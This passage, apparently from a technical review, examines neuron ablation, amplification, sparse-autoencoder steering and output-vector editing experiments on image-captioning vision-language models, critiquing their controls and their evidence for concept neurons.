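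| a cake with a message written on it | (no change) | (no change) | the day |
| a man surfing on a wave | a man in a kayak on a lake | a man in a kayak on a lake | a girl in the water |
| a man standing on a rock in the sea | (no change) | a kite soaring above the waves | a helicopter flying over the sea |
| the bridge at night | the bridge | the bridge | the night |
| the team during the match | the team | the group of people | the kids |
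| a man and his horse | (no change) | the soldiers | the soldiers |

(The photographs of the cathedral and the bridge carry the same identification number, so at least one label is wrong. This doesn't affect the captions.)

Some captions move to a neighbouring concept. The dog and cat become a lion and a lioness, then tigers, and the caption names some animal at every step. Ablation probably removed some finer information and left the coarse visual properties that BEIT passes on well. Other captions use broader or vaguer words. "Cathedral" becomes "church" and then disappears, while "team" becomes "group of people" and then just "group".

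Elsewhere the caption only loses a detail. "The bridge at night" becomes "the bridge" with 50 neurons off and stays that way with 1,600 off. With 3,200 off, the caption is "the night", so a word can go missing from a caption while the model still has the information needed to write it. With 50 legible neurons off, the caption keeps "at night" but replaces the bridge with a street, becoming "the street at night".

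In the remaining changes, the caption describes a different scene. The man and his horse become "the soldiers on the road" with 100 neurons off, and the man on a rock becomes a kite. The new scenes usually keep something of the old one. The caption for the man on the rock mentions waves, clouds or the sea at every step, even when a helicopter replaces the man. The cake is the exception, with a caption that becomes "a man who is a fan of football" with 3,200 neurons off and "a typewriter" with the same number of legible neurons off. Neither has any obvious connection with a cake, so the model may have been producing phrases that are common in captions generally.

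### The ranked noun often outlasts the other words

The ranking applies to the first noun in each caption, such as "man" in the caption of the man and his horse and "facade" in the caption of the cathedral. With 50 neurons off, five of the eight captions had changed, but all eight still contained their original first noun. The early changes affected other words, such as "surfing", "cathedral" and "at night".

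This table counts in how many of the eight captions the original first noun was gone:

| Neurons off | Share of all neurons | All top-ranked | Legible only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.02% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.04% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.09% | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 800 | 0.17% | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 1,600 | 0.35% | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| 3,200 | 0.70% | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 6,400 | 1.40% | 8 | 7 | 0 |

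Switching off random neurons changed the captions much less than switching off concept neurons, though eight photographs are a small sample. Only one of the 64 captions lost or changed a word, when "the facade of the cathedral" became "the facade" with 6,400 neurons off.

The count is crude in one respect, because a caption can lose a noun but still convey its meaning. With 800 legible neurons switched off, "a man surfing on a wave" becomes "a surfer riding a wave", which describes the same scene.

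The surfing photograph also shows why naming neurons after the word used to rank them is risky. Switching off the 50 neurons that contributed most to "man" changed the surfer in the caption to a man in a kayak, so at least some of those neurons probably carried information about surfing. A neuron that is active on breaking waves could well raise the logit of "man", because captions of such pictures often begin with a man. The attribution score includes every way a neuron makes the word more likely, so the top neurons for "man" need not represent men.

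Ablating more neurons doesn't always move the caption further from the original. With 100 neurons off, the dog and cat became "a lion and a zebra", but with 200 off they were "a dog and a cat" again. The extra 100 neurons may have supported "lion" even more than "dog". The attribution score can't show this because it measures only a neuron's effect on the logit of "dog", while the model's choice of word depends on how that logit compares with the others. A neuron that raises the logits of "dog" and "lion" equally can rank near the top for "dog", even though removing it wouldn't change the difference between them.

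### What BERTScore adds

Eight captions can't show how common these changes are. For the whole validation set, Schwettmann and colleagues used BERTScore, which is 1 for identical texts, to measure how similar each new caption was to the original. The average score fell as they switched off more neurons, whether they used all top-ranked neurons or only legible ones, and it fell much less with random neurons. For the eight examples, the mean score is 0.86 with the top 50 neurons off, 0.56 with the top 6,400 off, and 0.97 with 6,400 random neurons off.

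BERTScore is a reasonable way to detect that a caption has changed, but a poor way to measure how much worse it has become. "The bridge" scores 0.70 against "the bridge at night", although it is still a good description. "A helicopter flying over the sea" scores 0.69 against "a man standing on a rock in the sea". "A lion and a zebra", which gets both animals wrong, scores 0.71, slightly higher than either.

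BERTScore also compares the caption after ablation with the model's original caption, not with the photograph, so the score would drop even if ablation had corrected a mistake. Such corrections are probably rare, but this model is a mediocre captioner, so the original caption may be wrong.

### When many neurons go and nothing changes

The caption of the cake stayed exactly the same with the top 400 neurons switched off, and the caption of the man on the rock did not change with 100 off. A caption that does change can then stay the same as many more neurons are switched off. With 50 legible neurons off, "the team during the match" became "the team", and it was still "the team" with 6,400 off.

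This can happen because greedy decoding always picks the most probable word, and a word can lose most of its probability and still be the most probable. Suppose that "cake" has a probability of 0.50 and the next most likely word has 0.08. If ablation reduces "cake" to 0.10 and leaves the other word at 0.08, the model still writes "cake", even though the word's probability has fallen by 80%, which is the average fall with 6,400 neurons off.

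This example requires something specific of the rival, however. If ablation lowered only the logit of "cake", the probability that "cake" lost would go to all other words in proportion to what they had before. The other words would rise from a total of 0.50 to 0.90, a factor of 1.8, and the rival would rise with them from 0.08 to 0.144. It would then beat "cake". In general, if the noun starts with probability $p$ and its rival with $q$, and only the noun's logit falls, the word changes when the fall $d$ satisfies

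$$d > \ln\frac{p}{q}$$

For 0.50 and 0.08 this threshold is 1.83 logits, and the fall from 0.50 to 0.10 takes 2.20.

The rival word's probability can stay at 0.08 only if its logit also falls, by about 0.67 relative to the remaining words. That is plausible for related words, because neurons that support "cake" may also support "dessert". The lost probability then spreads over many unrelated words, none of which becomes likely enough to be chosen.

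The formula also shows why the number of neurons it takes to change a caption isn't comparable across captions. If two candidates start with probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30, lowering the first one's logit by 0.033 is enough to swap them. A caption that changes with 50 neurons off may have depended heavily on those neurons, or it may just have had a close runner-up. The noun's probability is more informative, but Schwettmann and colleagues report only its average over the dataset, not its value for each of the eight photographs with published captions.

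### One changed word alters the rest

Runoff, the influence of a caption's earlier words on its later ones, affects these captions too. After "a dog with a", "cat" is a natural next word. After "a lion and a", natural next words include "zebra" and "lioness", which the model wrote. The cat may therefore have disappeared for reasons that have little to do with cat neurons. With 6,400 legible neurons off, the caption reads "a tiger in the jungle", and presumably the word "tiger" prompted "jungle", not anything in the photograph.

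Even a changed article can have this effect. When "a man and his horse" became "the soldiers on the road", the first word to change was "a". "The" allows a plural noun, and after "the soldiers" the model can no longer continue with "and his horse". The caption lost the horse at that point, whether or not the model still had information about it.

To separate the two causes, one could give the model its original words, "a dog with a", and measure the probability of "cat" with the neurons off. If the probability stayed high, the ablation would have hurt "cat" only through the earlier words. If it fell, some of the neurons ranked for "dog" would also have helped produce "cat". Schwettmann and colleagues report no such test, so their evidence on causes is strongest for the first noun. Later words can show what the model falls back on, but changes in them shouldn't count as evidence that ablation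 removed separate concepts.

### Choosing neurons by the effect that is then measured

Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that modulating these neurons can remove concepts from captions. The problem with this conclusion is that they selected and tested the neurons on the same photograph and for the same word. They picked the neurons with the highest estimated effect on the word's logit, switched them off and found that the word became less likely.

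We would expect a large difference from random neurons here even if no neuron had a lasting tie to any concept. Suppose there are no dog neurons, and each neuron's effect on the logit of "dog" is noise, drawn afresh for each photograph from a bell curve centered on zero. The top 6,400 of the 458,752 neurons would then have an average effect of about 2.5 standard deviations, all in favor of "dog". If their effects simply added up, the total would be about 16,000 standard deviations. The effects of 6,400 random neurons would mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 80. The top-ranked set's total effect would therefore be about 200 times as large as the random set's.

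The experiment was a useful test of the score, which is only a linear estimate and could have failed. Removing thousands of neurons at once might have had little effect if later layers had compensated for the loss, or if the estimate had been badly wrong about neurons in combination. Instead, removing 1.4% of the neurons cut the word's probability by 80%. But each result concerns only one word on one photograph. To show that the neurons belong to a concept, one would have to choose them using some pictures of dogs and then switch them off while the model captions others.

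Researchers still often choose neurons by their effect. *NEAT* (2025), a method for finding concept neurons in text models, starts with a list of words that stand for a concept, such as hate, and feeds the model a vector that represents that concept. It then calculates how much the likelihood of the listed words changes when each neuron is off and keeps the neurons with the largest effects. This replaces the gradient estimate with a more direct calculation, but it makes a second measurement on the same words even less informative, because the neurons were chosen for their effect on those words.

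### What the random control leaves open

Schwettmann and colleagues drew their random neurons from the same layers as the top-ranked ones, which rules out that any disturbance in layers 5 to 10 would have the same result. But they did not match the neurons on activation. The attribution score favours strongly active neurons, so a random neuron is likely to be much less active, and setting a value near zero to exactly zero changes almost nothing.

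Switching off random neurons therefore disturbs the model much less, as well as targeting less relevant neurons. A fairer control would use random neurons with similar activations or, better still, ones that add vectors of similar length to the residual stream. If the caption still mentioned the dog, the size of the disturbance would no longer explain the difference between the two conditions.

The more important missing control is switching off another concept's neurons. Schwettmann and colleagues already had rankings for every photograph in the dataset, so they could have switched off the top 800 neurons for "bridge" while the model captioned the dog and cat. If the caption still named a dog, this would be good evidence that the neurons ranked for "dog" had a specific role. If it named a tiger, their role would look much less specific. Both sets come from the top of a ranking by the same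 score, so this control would also largely match them for activation, although the "bridge" neurons may be less active on a picture of a dog.

There is some reason to think the result would have been mixed. When Sato and Takagi disturbed neurons chosen by the gradient score alone, MiniGPT-4 often failed to name other objects too. They used a different model and added noise instead of ablating neurons, so the result may not carry over to GPT-J. They summarise the 2023 experiments as showing neurons that respond to specific concepts and have a causal effect on captions, but these are two findings with separate evidence. The tests on object outlines and ImageNet classes examine what the neurons respond to, and the ablation test examines what happens to a caption without them. No test in the 2023 study shows that the effect on captions is itself specific to a concept.

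### Tests with stronger controls in 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have directly repeated the 2023 experiment on a captioning model from 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute for the control it lacked comes from work on question answering. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons tied to particular cultures in Qwen2.5-VL, Pangea and a version of LLaVA. They used English translations of CVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs from different countries.

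They began by splitting the questions into two halves. On one half, they recorded how often each neuron had a positive activation while the model was answering questions about each culture correctly. If $P^{(c)}$ is that share for culture $c$, the score that they propose for a neuron is

$$s(c) = P^{(c)} - \max_{c' \neq c} P^{(c')}$$

for the culture on which the neuron is active most often. The neuron isn't eligible for any other culture. A neuron that is active on everything scores near zero, because its second-best culture is almost level with its best.

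For each culture, Zhao and colleagues then switched off the 1% of neurons with the highest scores and asked the model the other half of the questions. They had chosen these neurons only by their activations, not by whether the model depended on them, so the ablation could have failed. For comparison, they also asked about other cultures with one culture's neurons switched off, and tested switching off a random set of the same size. Switching off a culture's neurons disproportionately hurt performance on questions about that culture and had limited effects on the rest.

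In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered a question about tilgul, an Indian sweet made from sesame and jaggery. It gave the same answer with random neurons switched off, but a wrong one after the neurons selected for Indian cultures were switched off.

This is better evidence of a selective effect than anything in the 2023 ablation experiment, and it comes from more recent models. Zhao and colleagues switched off a similar share of neurons (1%, compared with up to 1.4%), and their test across cultures makes up for a weakness in their random set, which they matched for neither layer nor activation. But a culture is a much looser category than a dog, since it covers food, clothes, buildings and more. A multiple-choice question also limits what a wrong answer reveals, because the model has to pick one of the options. In a caption, the model can call a dog a tiger, which shows what information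 is left.

Studies of other kinds of neuron use similar standards. *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (2026) counts a set of neurons in a multimodal model as causally relevant to an emotion only if switching the set off or turning it up affects that emotion selectively, and more strongly than doing the same to a random set of the same size. *CRANE* (2026) applies a comparable rule to languages in text models. It gives a set of neurons a high score when removing them does a lot of harm to the target language and little harm even to the worst-affected other language. The rule is relative, so a neuron can serve several languages and still count as belonging mainly to one.

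The eight caption sequences from 2023 are incomplete by this standard because they show the loss for the target word but not the largest loss for any other word.

In the closest recent experiment on image descriptions, *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025) had a different purpose, which was to find how few neurons they could remove before a model stopped working. They asked LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, both from 2023, to describe photographs of ten kinds of object. They ranked the neurons by activation alone for LLaVA-1.5 and by activation times gradient for InstructBLIP, averaged over many pictures. InstructBLIP collapsed after losing between 1,200 neurons (for cars) and 10,600 (for trains). Removing only five neurons made LLaVA-1.5 write nothing at all in every category.

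GPT-J did not collapse like this. Even "a typewriter" and "the day" are fluent English, so the dog's disappearance from the captions was not simply a breakdown of language. But any random control can miss a few critical neurons like the five in LLaVA-1.5. If GPT-J had five neurons on which every caption depended, a random draw of 6,400 from the whole model would miss all five about 93% of the time. So the stable captions in the random condition don't rule out that such neurons exist, or that some of them were among the top-ranked neurons that Schwettmann and colleagues switched off.

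## What captions say when neurons are turned up or rewritten

Switching a neuron off only removes what it was adding. If a caption stops mentioning a dog when hundreds of neurons are off, the model needed those neurons to write "dog", but turning them up might not make it write "dog" about a picture of something else. Testing this requires turning neurons up or changing what they add. Schwettmann and colleagues did neither in their 2023 ablation study, so the evidence comes from later work on other models.

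### Three ways to change a neuron

A neuron with activation $A$ and output vector $w$ adds its contribution score, $A\,(w\cdot v_c)$, directly to the logit of word $c$. There are three ways to change this amount:

| Intervention | New contribution | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the activation by $g$ | $gA\,(w\cdot v_c)$ | $(g-1)\,A\,(w\cdot v_c)$ |
| Set the activation to $\alpha$ | $\alpha\,(w\cdot v_c)$ | $(\alpha-A)\,(w\cdot v_c)$ |
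| Add $\Delta w$ to the output vector | $A\,(w+\Delta w)\cdot v_c$ | $A\,(\Delta w\cdot v_c)$ |

Zero ablation sets $g$ or $\alpha$ to 0. Like the score, these formulas apply only at the position where the model writes, and they leave out normalisation and any effect through later layers.

Suppose a neuron adds 0.1 to the logit of "horse". Switching it off removes 0.1, which lowers the word's odds by about 10%. Multiplying its activation by 10 raises its contribution to 1.0, so the logit rises by 0.9 and the odds grow by a factor of about 2.5. If the probability of "horse" was 10%, it would rise to 21%.

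Ablating a neuron can remove no more than it contributed, but amplification has no such limit. If ten neurons each add 0.1 logits to a word, switching them all off lowers the word's logit by 1. Multiplying them all by 10 raises it by 9, which would take the word's probability from 0.1% to 89% if nothing else changed. A few neurons can therefore have a large effect when amplified even if ablating them does almost nothing.

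Multiplying a neuron's activation can't insert a concept when the activation is zero, because the result is still zero. In GPT-J, it can even suppress the concept, because GELU turns moderately negative inputs into slightly negative outputs. An inactive horse neuron may have an activation of −0.05, for example. Multiplying that by 10 gives −0.5, which makes the model less likely to say "horse". Rewriting the output vector also fails when the neuron is inactive, because the activation multiplies the new vector too. To make a model mention a horse that isn't in the picture, one has to set the activation to a chosen value.

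The interventions also differ in how long they last. Researchers can change an activation for one picture, or only at certain positions. Replacing a neuron's output vector changes the model's weights, so it affects every later input that activates the neuron.

### Turning up the model's own neurons

Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, doubled the activations of neurons in LLaVA-1.5 while studying questions that mention something the picture doesn't show. If a dog is lying in a meadow, the model may correctly answer "What is the dog lying on?" but say yes when asked whether the dog is lying on a bed. LLaVA-1.5 answered 88.6% of the open questions correctly. On yes-or-no questions, it was right 95.2% of the time when the correct answer was yes, but only 48.0% when it was no.

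Kim and colleagues compared each neuron's activations on words for things in the picture with its activations on words for absent things. The less the two distributions overlapped, the higher the neuron's score. They took the top 100 neurons in each of layers 8 to 16, or about 0.26% of the model's neurons, and doubled or zeroed their activations on the content words of each question:

| Change to the activations | Correct when the answer is yes | Correct when the answer is no |
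|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 48.0% |
| 900 selected neurons doubled | 95.2% | 50.5% |
| 900 random neurons doubled | 95.2% | 47.7% |
| 900 selected neurons zeroed | 96.0% | 41.5% |
| 900 random neurons zeroed | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The percentages are consistent with 600 questions of each kind, so doubling the selected neurons added 15 correct answers and zeroing them removed 39. Doing the same to random neurons changed the count by two or three. The gain from doubling is small but in the predicted direction. It didn't come from a general tendency to say no, since the number of correct yes answers didn't fall.

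The difference between 15 and 39 is a little surprising, because doubling a neuron's activation adds exactly the vector that zeroing it removes. If the later layers responded in proportion, the logits would move equally far in both directions. Accuracy could still change by different amounts, because it changes only when an answer flips between yes and no, and more answers may have been close to the threshold on one side.

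Kim and colleagues seem to have selected and tested the neurons on the same set of questions. This matters less for doubling than for zeroing. They computed the scores using only questions the model had already answered correctly, so the answers that became correct after doubling came from questions not used to select the neurons.

These neurons responded in much the same way to whatever was absent, though, whether a woman or a boy, so they aren't concept neurons in the way a horse neuron is. The experiment shows that turning up a model's own neurons can affect its answers fairly selectively, but not that it can put a particular object into a caption.

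The same is true of HONES (2026), which Wang and colleagues propose in *From Heads to Neurons*. It ranks neurons by how much they contribute to a task through the attention heads that matter for it, then scales the activations of the top ones. Wang and colleagues report that this scaling improved two models' performance on four tasks that combine images and text. A task involves many concepts, so a task neuron is even less like a horse neuron than a culture neuron is. But the improvement is a useful result, because random damage to a model would rarely produce it.

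### Steering with latents in the image encoder

Much more vivid examples of inserted concepts come from units outside the language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on patch vectors from CLIP, the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5. The autoencoder has about 65,000 features, called latents, of which only about 20 are active at a time. It converts the active latents back into a patch vector, which then goes to the language model.

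To steer the model, Pach and colleagues set one latent to a value $\alpha$ at every patch. If the latent's activation was $a$ and its own output vector is $d$, each patch vector changes by

$$(\alpha - a)\,d$$

This uses the same arithmetic as setting a neuron's activation, but a neuron is part of the captioning model, whereas a latent exists only in an extra network that somebody trained and attached. A different training run could divide the same vectors into different latents. Because this autoencoder sits inside the image encoder, the intervention changes what the language model receives without directly editing its neurons. If the output then mentions pencils, the language model can evidently turn a pencil direction in its visual input into words about pencils, but which of its neurons do this remains unknown.

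The autoencoder also reconstructs the original vectors imperfectly. In one of Pach and colleagues' comparisons, a version with 20 active latents captured 66.8% of their variation. A fair baseline for steering is therefore the model with the autoencoder attached and no latent changed, not the original model.

Researchers put up with this because latents are easier to interpret. Pach and colleagues scored each unit by how similar the pictures that activate it are to each other, with 1 as the maximum. After layer 22 of CLIP, the best latent scored 1.00 and the best of the encoder's original units scored 0.01. One original unit responded to both mobile phones and rulers. However, these original units are individual numbers in the encoder's residual stream, not hidden units of its feed-forward layers, so the result is only weak evidence about neurons like GPT-J's.

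In their best-known example, Pach and colleagues gave LLaVA a plain white image and asked for a short love poem. The first poem mentioned the colour white. As they raised the value of a latent that responds to pencils, the poem took on more attributes of pencils, and at the highest value it was only about pencils. Turning latents down also worked. When they made the latent for knives negative, LLaVA first described a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board as showing wooden utensils, then left out the knives altogether while still mentioning the strawberries and the board.

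A larger test shows that steering works beyond these cases. Pach and colleagues asked LLaVA to describe the white image in exactly one word, and repeated this with each of the first 1,000 latents set to 100. They used CLIP to measure how well the word matched the pictures that most activate the latent. The average similarity was 0.212 without steering and 0.259 with it. Correct pairs of pictures and class names scored 0.283 and random pairs 0.185, so steering closed about two thirds of the gap between the unsteered answers and correct ones. Steering ten latents on 1,000 ordinary photographs had a similar effect, raising the score from 0.211 to 0.263.

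### Correcting false answers with the same latents

In *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*, Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used almost the same kind of autoencoder to study why models report things that aren't there. One of their pictures shows two people walking with a partly hidden sheep. LLaVA-1.5 described the sheep correctly but answered yes when asked if there was a dog. A latent for dogs was active alongside those for sheep. When Lyu and colleagues set the dog latent to −10, the answer changed to no.

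The correction shows only that the model's answer about dogs depends on this direction. The model may not see the sheep any more accurately. Pach and colleagues had already used negative values to make LLaVA overlook knives that were in the picture. Setting the dog latent to −10 would presumably make the model deny a real dog too, but Lyu and colleagues report no such check for this latent.

Their example of a black apple is more convincing because they intervened in two ways. LLaVA called the apple red, and a latent for red strawberries was unusually active. The answer changed to "black" when they suppressed the strawberry latent, and also when they left it alone and turned up two latents for apples. If the strawberry latent had been a random disturbance, there would be no reason for turning up the apple latents to have the same effect as suppressing it.

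Lyu and colleagues also zeroed whole groups of latents and tested the model on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Zeroing the latents specific to each image cut accuracy from 84.6% to 63.1%, while zeroing a random group left it at 84.3%. The random group is a weak control, though, because they drew it from outside the 20 most active latents. The autoencoder keeps only about 20 active at a time, so many of the random latents were probably already at zero.

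Their full method, Contrastive Neuron Steering, doesn't require anyone to choose a latent by hand. It runs the image encoder on the picture and on a noisy copy. If a latent's activation is $a$ on the clean picture and $a'$ on the noisy one, its new value is

$$a + \lambda\,(a - a')$$

A strength of $\lambda = 1$ worked best. At that setting, a latent that the noise reduces to zero doubles, one that the noise doesn't affect stays the same, and one that only the noise activates becomes negative. Ten latents that were among the most active on every picture keep their original values, since they carry no information about any particular scene.

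Lyu and colleagues measured the accuracy of captions rather than the effect on a particular concept. After the intervention, the share of captions mentioning at least one object that wasn't in the picture fell from 55.1% to 51.2% for LLaVA-1.5, from 57.4% to 52.2% for InstructBLIP, and only from 30.2% to 29.2% for the newer LLaVA-NeXT. On another benchmark, LLaVA-1.5's descriptions covered slightly more of the objects in the picture (52.4%, up from 51.0%), which suggests that it didn't reduce errors just by mentioning fewer things. Lyu and colleagues let the models sample their words at random by default, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

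In both studies the autoencoder is in the image encoder. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method in the language model. They used autoencoders trained on the language model's activations for text, whose latents already have verbal labels. Then they trained the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model so that its output would fit these latents. By adding or subtracting a latent's output vector at selected patches, they could change "A running dog" to "A running cat" without changing the rest of the scene. Compared with the best methods that work only on the image encoder, they report improvements of 35% for removing objects and 47% for replacing them.

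Choosing patches makes sense only if the information about the dog is at the patches that show the dog. With DINOv2 as the image encoder and the smallest language model tested, the patch that most activated a concept was inside the right object 92.7% of the time, compared with 20.1% for CLIP. CLIP's low figure may be one reason Pach and colleagues set their latents at every patch, although this also meant that LLaVA received a picture with pencil everywhere.

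The captions from Kravets and colleagues' experiment are closer to a test of the language model's own concepts, because the directions come from text. But the researchers had trained the joining layer to make image vectors fit those directions, so the experiment shows that a picture can be put into the language model's textual terms, not that an ordinary captioning model does this.

### Adding noise to five output vectors

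Pan and colleagues worked on the model's own neurons, but changed their output vectors instead of their activations. They first tested whether a caption depends on the neurons with the highest contribution scores. For each noun in a caption, they added random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 to every number in the output vectors of the top five neurons.

LLaVA had described one photograph as a tree with many branches and leaves against a blue sky. This is what it wrote afterwards:

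| Neurons with noise | New caption |
|---|---|
| Top five for "leaves" | A tree with branches, surrounded by more branches and "Homosassa, Florida" |
| Top five for "sky" | A tree with leaves, possibly a palm, with no mention of the sky |
| Top five for "tree" | A loop of phrases about "Hamon's Garden" |
| Top five for "branches" | An endless string that begins "ameshupelagea" |
| Five random neurons | The original caption, word for word |

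"Leaves" and "sky" disappeared from captions that are otherwise readable, while the noise for "tree" and "branches" produced gibberish.

Pan and colleagues tested 22 nouns across the five photographs for which they publish results. The noun was gone from 18 of the new captions, but four of those were nonsense or close to it, including one that described "eradicated trees" standing on more eradicated trees. The four nouns that remained were "building", "village", "street" and "tree" (in another photograph). Some captions only replaced the noun with a related word, such as "person" for "man", "countryside" for "field" and "building" for "tower", so the model still had most of the information. These are selected examples, and Pan and colleagues give no success rate.

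Only five neurons were needed, compared with dozens or hundreds in the 2023 ablations, but the noise is much larger than it sounds. An output vector in this version of LLaVA has 5,120 numbers, so the noise vector is about $0.5\sqrt{5120} \approx 36$ units long. Individual weights in such models are usually no more than a few hundredths, which would make the original vector a few units long at most, so the noise all but replaces it. The test therefore removes what the neuron was adding and also adds a random vector that is perhaps ten times as large or more.

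The gibberish may come from this second part. Because Pan and colleagues changed the weights, the noise is the same every time the neuron is active. It favours the same few arbitrary tokens at each step, which can get a caption stuck in a loop. The missing nouns are better evidence about the neurons than the breakdowns are, but they still don't show whether losing the old vector or adding a new one caused the change. Switching the same five neurons off would have distinguished the two effects.

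The random control has the same weakness as in the 2023 study, because the random neurons were probably much less active than the top five, and noise in an inactive neuron changes nothing.

### Rewriting output vectors to swap one noun for another

Since noise sometimes removed a noun and left the rest of the caption alone, Pan and colleagues tried a more careful change. To turn "cat" into "monkey", they again took the top five neurons for "cat" and looked for a new output vector $w' = w + \Delta w$ for each one. Let $v_0$ be the vocabulary vector of the old word and $v_1$ that of the new one. They minimised

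$$\text{loss} = A\,(w'\cdot v_0 - w'\cdot v_1) + \beta\,\lVert \Delta w \rVert_2$$

The first part falls as the neuron comes to favour "monkey" over "cat". The second part penalises large changes in order to protect the rest of the model's vocabulary. They set $\beta$ to 4 and took 1,000 steps of size 0.001. These steps don't require running the model again, because the activation $A$ is already known from the ranking.

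Here are the captions for a photograph of a white cat asleep in a tree:

| New word | LLaVA | InstructBLIP | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| monkey | a white monkey sleeping in a tree | a white monkey sleeping in a tree | a white monkey sleeping on a tree branch |
| clock | a white clock sitting on a tree stump | a white clock sleeping in a tree | a clock clocking in a tree trunk |
| iPhone | a white iPhone lying on a tree stump | a white iPhone 3Gs sitting on a tree stump | a white iPhone sitting on a tree branch |
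| food | a white food in a tree | a white food sleeping in a tree | a white food food sleeping on a tree branch |

The edit seems to have swapped the whole concept in the monkey captions but only the word in the food captions. A model wouldn't normally describe any picture as "a white food in a tree", and InstructBLIP's caption still describes the food as asleep. The cat's colour, posture and surroundings stayed in the caption because the edit changed only the noun.

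The other published edits gave similar results. When Pan and colleagues changed "forest" to "hall", LLaVA wrote about a "hallway of a cave". Changing "boat" to "horse" produced "a horse-drawn carriage", and changing "flower" to "road" produced "a red roadside plant". In each case, the model wrote the target token and then extended it into a longer word that suited the scene. The model also tends to repeat the new word. A dog became "a white bag bag bag", and a rock became "a towering tower towering over him". The edited neurons may stay active after the model writes the new word, which would make the model likely to write it again.

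The mathematics of the loss explains why the edit is so blunt. Write $D$ for the distance between the two vocabulary vectors, and take a neuron with a positive activation. Moving its output vector by one unit straight from "cat" towards "monkey" lowers the first part of the loss by $AD$ and raises the penalty by 4. If $AD$ is below 4, the best change is none at all. If it is above 4, each further unit lowers the loss as much as the last, so there is no best value, and the vector just keeps moving until the 1,000 steps are up. By then it has moved by $AD - 4$, and the direct effect on the gap between the two logits is

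$$AD\,(AD - 4)$$

For a neuron with $AD = 6$, the shift is 12 logits in favour of "monkey", which multiplies the odds by about 160,000. If the code squares the penalty, as programs often do, there is a best value and the shift is 4.5 logits. The result doesn't depend on the original vector $w$, so any neuron with the same activation would have worked equally well. The edit's success alone therefore doesn't show that these neurons stood for cats.

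The settings may also have needed some tuning, since Pan and colleagues say they used them for most images. *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier preprint of the work, includes LLaVA's caption for the change from "cat" to "clock", which began "a clock clockwise, a clock on a tree".

Testing an edit on other pictures is more informative, because it can work there only if the same neurons become active again. Pan and colleagues edited LLaVA using a photograph of a bird on a beach, with "cat" as the new word. When they then showed it a photograph of a pigeon in a puddle, it wrote "a cat sitting in a puddle of water". With "horse" as the new word, the caption described a horse in a pond. So at least some of the edited neurons were also active when LLaVA was about to write about a different bird. Neither edit changed the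 caption for a photograph of a river and a waterfall with no bird in it.

This test used one other bird and one picture without any animal. A photograph of a dog would have been a harder test, because different animals can share a top neuron. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, neuron 2461 in layer 27 of LLaVA ranks first for "dog", and nearly all its decoded tokens are forms of that word. In another example, the same neuron ranks first for "cat". Rewriting it to turn dogs into mice in captions would probably turn a few cats into mice too.

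### What amplification adds, and where it misleads

When a caption loses a word after an ablation, the cause may be more general damage to the model. Such damage is a poor explanation for the appearance of a particular new word that the researchers named in advance. Pach and colleagues worked out what a latent stood for from the pictures that activate it, then turned it up while the model was shown a white image. The model's one-word answers moved towards the content of those pictures, which very few of the answers a disturbed model might give would have matched.

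Amplification has the opposite weakness, because it may set a unit to a value that the unit never reaches when the model captions real pictures. Amplifying a neuron whose output vector favours "horse" will promote the word, even if the neuron is inactive on every photograph of a horse. Ablation would reveal this, because removing the neuron would change nothing. The two tests are therefore much stronger when run on the same units and inputs. Kim and colleagues did this for their 900 neurons, and the two tests had opposite effects, as they should. For neurons tied to a single object, the corresponding experiment would be to zero the horse neurons on pictures of horses and set them to their usual horse-picture values on pictures without horses.

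Setting a neuron to a very large value gives results that mean little, because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the last multiplication. Suppose the neuron's vector is 1 unit long in a stream where everything else adds up to 50 units at right angles to it. Multiplying the neuron's value by 10 shrinks everything else by about 2% after rescaling, and multiplying it by 100 shrinks everything else by 55%, including the information about the picture and the grammar of the sentence.

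With still larger factors, only the neuron's own vector is left. If the neuron is in the last layer, the model then ranks its vocabulary by how well each token matches that vector, which is also how researchers obtain the decoded tokens. A caption that reads "horses horses horses" at a factor of 1,000 would add nothing to what they could already read from the weights. If the neuron is in an earlier layer, the later layers receive an input unlike any in training, and their output is unpredictable.

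Some of these experiments set units to values they can't produce on their own. GELU's output never goes below about −0.17, so multiplying a slightly negative activation in GPT-J by 10 can push it below that minimum. Lyu and colleagues set the dog latent to −10, although their latents are never negative in normal use. They also found that their general method works less well when $\lambda$ is too large, probably because it then amplifies false signals along with real ones.

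A sensible limit on amplification would be the highest activation the unit reaches on real pictures of its concept. It also helps to show the output across the whole range of values, as Pach and colleagues did with the pencil unit. At moderate settings, LLaVA still wrote a love poem with some pencil imagery, but at the highest setting it no longer wrote a love poem.

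## What can distort the measured effect

When researchers switch a neuron off and the probability of "horse" falls, the size of the fall depends on what the neuron was adding, what value they put in its place, whether other parts of the model make up for the loss, and how much unrelated damage the change does. The replacement value can make the neuron's contribution look larger or smaller than it is. Compensation makes it look smaller, and general damage usually makes it look larger.

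### The value that replaces the activation

A transformer has no setting for a missing neuron, so an ablation has to replace the neuron's value with another, as Oskin points out in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026). Researchers normally use zero, the neuron's mean over many inputs, or its value on a different input.

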